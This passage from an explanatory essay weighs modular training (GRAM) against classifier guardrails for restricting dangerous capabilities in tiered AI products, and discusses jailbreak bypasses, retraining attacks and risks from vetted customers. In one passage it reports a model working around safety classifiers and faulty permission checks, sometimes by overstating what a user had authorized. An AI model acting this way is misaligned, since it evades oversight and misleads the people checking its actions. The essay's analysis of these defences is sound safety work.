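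In the third experiment, the team trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the compute ratio for removed subjects fell as the models grew. This is encouraging, though the team trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. It also changed part of the training procedure at 5 billion parameters, which raised GRAM's result on the subject it kept.

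GRAM's fivefold saving over filtering is for five combinations of abilities. Filtering needs a full training run for each combination, while GRAM uses about as much computing as one ordinary run for all of them. With all 16 combinations, the saving would be sixteenfold. But Anthropic considers it too expensive to train several filtered versions of a leading model, so GRAM would make a new kind of access control affordable rather than reduce anyone's current costs.

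### What the experiments leave open

The largest model tested was probably far smaller than the restricted models that companies sell. A compute ratio also compares a model only with others of its own size. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that bigger models remain better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A very large model with its virology module off might therefore be better at virology than a small one with the module on, and an attacker cares only about how capable the model is.

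The simulated attacker was weak. In the realistic test, the team retrained each model on 512 passages per subject, about 1.3% of the amount used in the original training. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more material would recover part of the ability even from a filtered model. This risk matters most if someone steals or publishes the parameters, because customers of a hosted model can't retrain it unless the provider offers that service.

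A customer could more easily paste virology papers into the conversation and ask the model to work from them. In an online discussion of the method, Roland and colleagues reply that the developer of a hosted model could monitor what customers paste in, and that making an attacker supply all that material is better than giving it away. Both points are reasonable, but the first depends on monitoring conversations, which is a guardrail.

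The cybersecurity result is weaker evidence than it looks. The module learned from academic papers about security, cryptography, networks and operating systems, and the team measured how well the model predicted such papers. Nobody tested whether switching off the module stopped the model from writing an exploit. Writing one also takes ordinary programming skill, and the core still learned from 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary computer code.

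If a harmful ability overlaps too much with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly. Roland and colleagues call this problem entangled capabilities. They also don't know how GRAM would interact with the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

### One model, two products

Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. It uses classifiers to separate the public customers of Fable 5 from the restricted customers of Mythos 5, since the two products have the same parameters, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

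In Fable 5, the cybersecurity check has two stages. A small detector called a probe examines the numbers the model computes internally while processing each conversation. If the probe detects something suspicious, it passes the conversation to a separate language model, the classifier. The system combines both results to decide whether to block. If it blocks, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead on most of Anthropic's services, and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect directly get an error unless they have set up another model to take over.

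Anthropic approves a security team for Mythos 5 by exempting the team from this check. A customer's entry in the access matrix therefore determines which guardrails apply to them, and the permission would have no effect without the classifier.

The classifier works well on standard tests. In ExploitBench, a model tries to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Mythos 5 gained full control on more than half of them. When Anthropic ran the same test with Fable 5's safeguards, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 steps. None of these attempts used tricks to fool the classifier.

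The gap between the tiers is large. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts, while Opus 4.8 did so in about 22, even with its safeguards off.

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic reported that people seeking rewards had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break its cybersecurity safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one during brief testing.

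### The safety margin and its price

A classifier has to draw a line somewhere between clearly harmless and clearly dangerous requests. Anthropic draws it well inside the harmless side and calls the gap between the line and the ambiguous requests a safety margin. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

Suppose a model receives 1 million harmless and 100 harmful requests about code each day. With a narrow margin, the classifier might block 0.1% of the harmless requests and miss 1% of the harmful ones, which is 1,000 mistaken blocks and one harmful answer a day. With a wide margin, it might block 2% and miss 0.1%, which is 20,000 mistaken blocks a day and one harmful answer every ten days. The wide margin is worth having only if each harmful answer could do a lot of damage.

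The margin also makes some jailbreaks less serious. A user who tricks the classifier slightly may get an answer that it would normally block but that is very unlikely to cause harm. Anthropic says this was true of the bypass that led to the government's order of 12 June. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

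When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, some less capable ones found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the bypass, but Alex Stamos's review of Amazon's analysis supported the same conclusion.

Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway, which blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic expects the rare answers that get through to be too vague to help an attacker. The figure does not show how well the classifier would block unreported techniques.

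The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the size of the increase. The fix therefore inconveniences programmers who had nothing to do with the bypass, although by Anthropic's account the flaw gave attackers nothing new.

The margin is even wider in biology. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8 because it was no longer confident that blocking a short list of weapons-related subjects was enough. The blogger Zvi wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the range of questions that triggered this switch was sometimes "comically" broad.

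Blocking a whole subject has a technical advantage, though, because a classifier can recognize that a question is about viruses much more easily than it can judge whether the person asking means harm. The provider can then assess purpose by vetting users. If biologists can apply for an exemption, the provider can use a cruder classifier and block more borderline questions, because the people most affected by mistaken blocks have a way around them. Students and hobbyists who don't qualify still have to use the weaker model for those questions.

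### When an approved customer errs or turns hostile

Approving a customer removes guardrails in the field where that customer could do the most harm. A security tester with Mythos 5 might mistype a network address and attack a stranger's server. Another might secretly start working for a criminal group.

Anthropic still lists real-time classifiers among its protections against using Mythos 5 for chemical and biological weapons. A dishonest tester who could get an exploit should therefore still struggle to get help with a pathogen.

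The model's own judgement is a less reliable protection. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, a later version, accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. An approved tester who falsely claims to have a company's permission may therefore be more likely to get help from the restricted model than from a less powerful one.

The model can also exceed its instructions when the customer is honest, and vetting customers does not prevent this. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Together with a related kind of misbehaviour, these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. At a million responses a day, that could still mean dozens of incidents daily.

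Access control can handle some of these problems without examining any content. If the model runs on the provider's computers, the provider can restrict the model's connections to network addresses that the customer has proved it owns. A connection to the mistyped address then fails, whether the address was entered by accident or on purpose. The provider could also require a second approved employee to authorize each session with the restricted model, so a dishonest tester would need an accomplice.

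Neither measure stops a customer from copying an exploit and using it elsewhere, and there may be very little time to notice. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known Windows flaw. Anthropic retains data for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms, but this only helps investigators afterwards. Stopping the customer would require an automatic check during the session, but a tester's legitimate exploit may look exactly like a criminal's.

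### Does access control replace guardrails, depend on them or move them?

Access control can replace guardrails if the provider withholds the whole model. Between April and June 2026, people outside Project Glasswing could not misuse Mythos Preview through their own accounts, because those accounts had no access to it.

The public also lost everything else the model could do. Few Fable 5 sessions triggered a switch to the weaker model, so withholding Fable 5 would have blocked many harmless uses to stop a few dangerous ones. A provider that wants to sell a capable model widely needs guardrails to allow the harmless majority of uses.

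When approved and unapproved customers share a model, access control depends on guardrails. Established engineering lets the server reliably identify who is asking, but only a classifier or a trained refusal can determine that an answer should be withheld from that customer. Classical access control designs can't do this because they assume someone has already divided the protected material into separate objects.

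With modular training such as GRAM, developers have to decide during training which texts count as dangerous, but nothing has to recognize a dangerous request during a conversation. They can take months over the labels instead of a fraction of a second, and an attacker can't talk the model into using a module that is switched off. But mistakes are harder to correct. Anthropic trained a new classifier within about two weeks of the June order, while fixing a wrong boundary between modules might require retraining the whole model.

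A module could probably take over more of the classifier's work in some subjects than in others. When Roland and colleagues switched off a module and examined sample sentences, the model's predictions got worse mainly on specialist terms, such as "viral" and "fission". This suggests that expert knowledge of viruses or nuclear physics is at least partly separable from the model's other knowledge. The knowledge needed to write exploits overlaps much more with ordinary programming, and Anthropic's revised classifier already confuses the two. People labelling training data would also have trouble telling them apart, so cybersecurity is likely to need guardrails during the conversation for longer than biology does.
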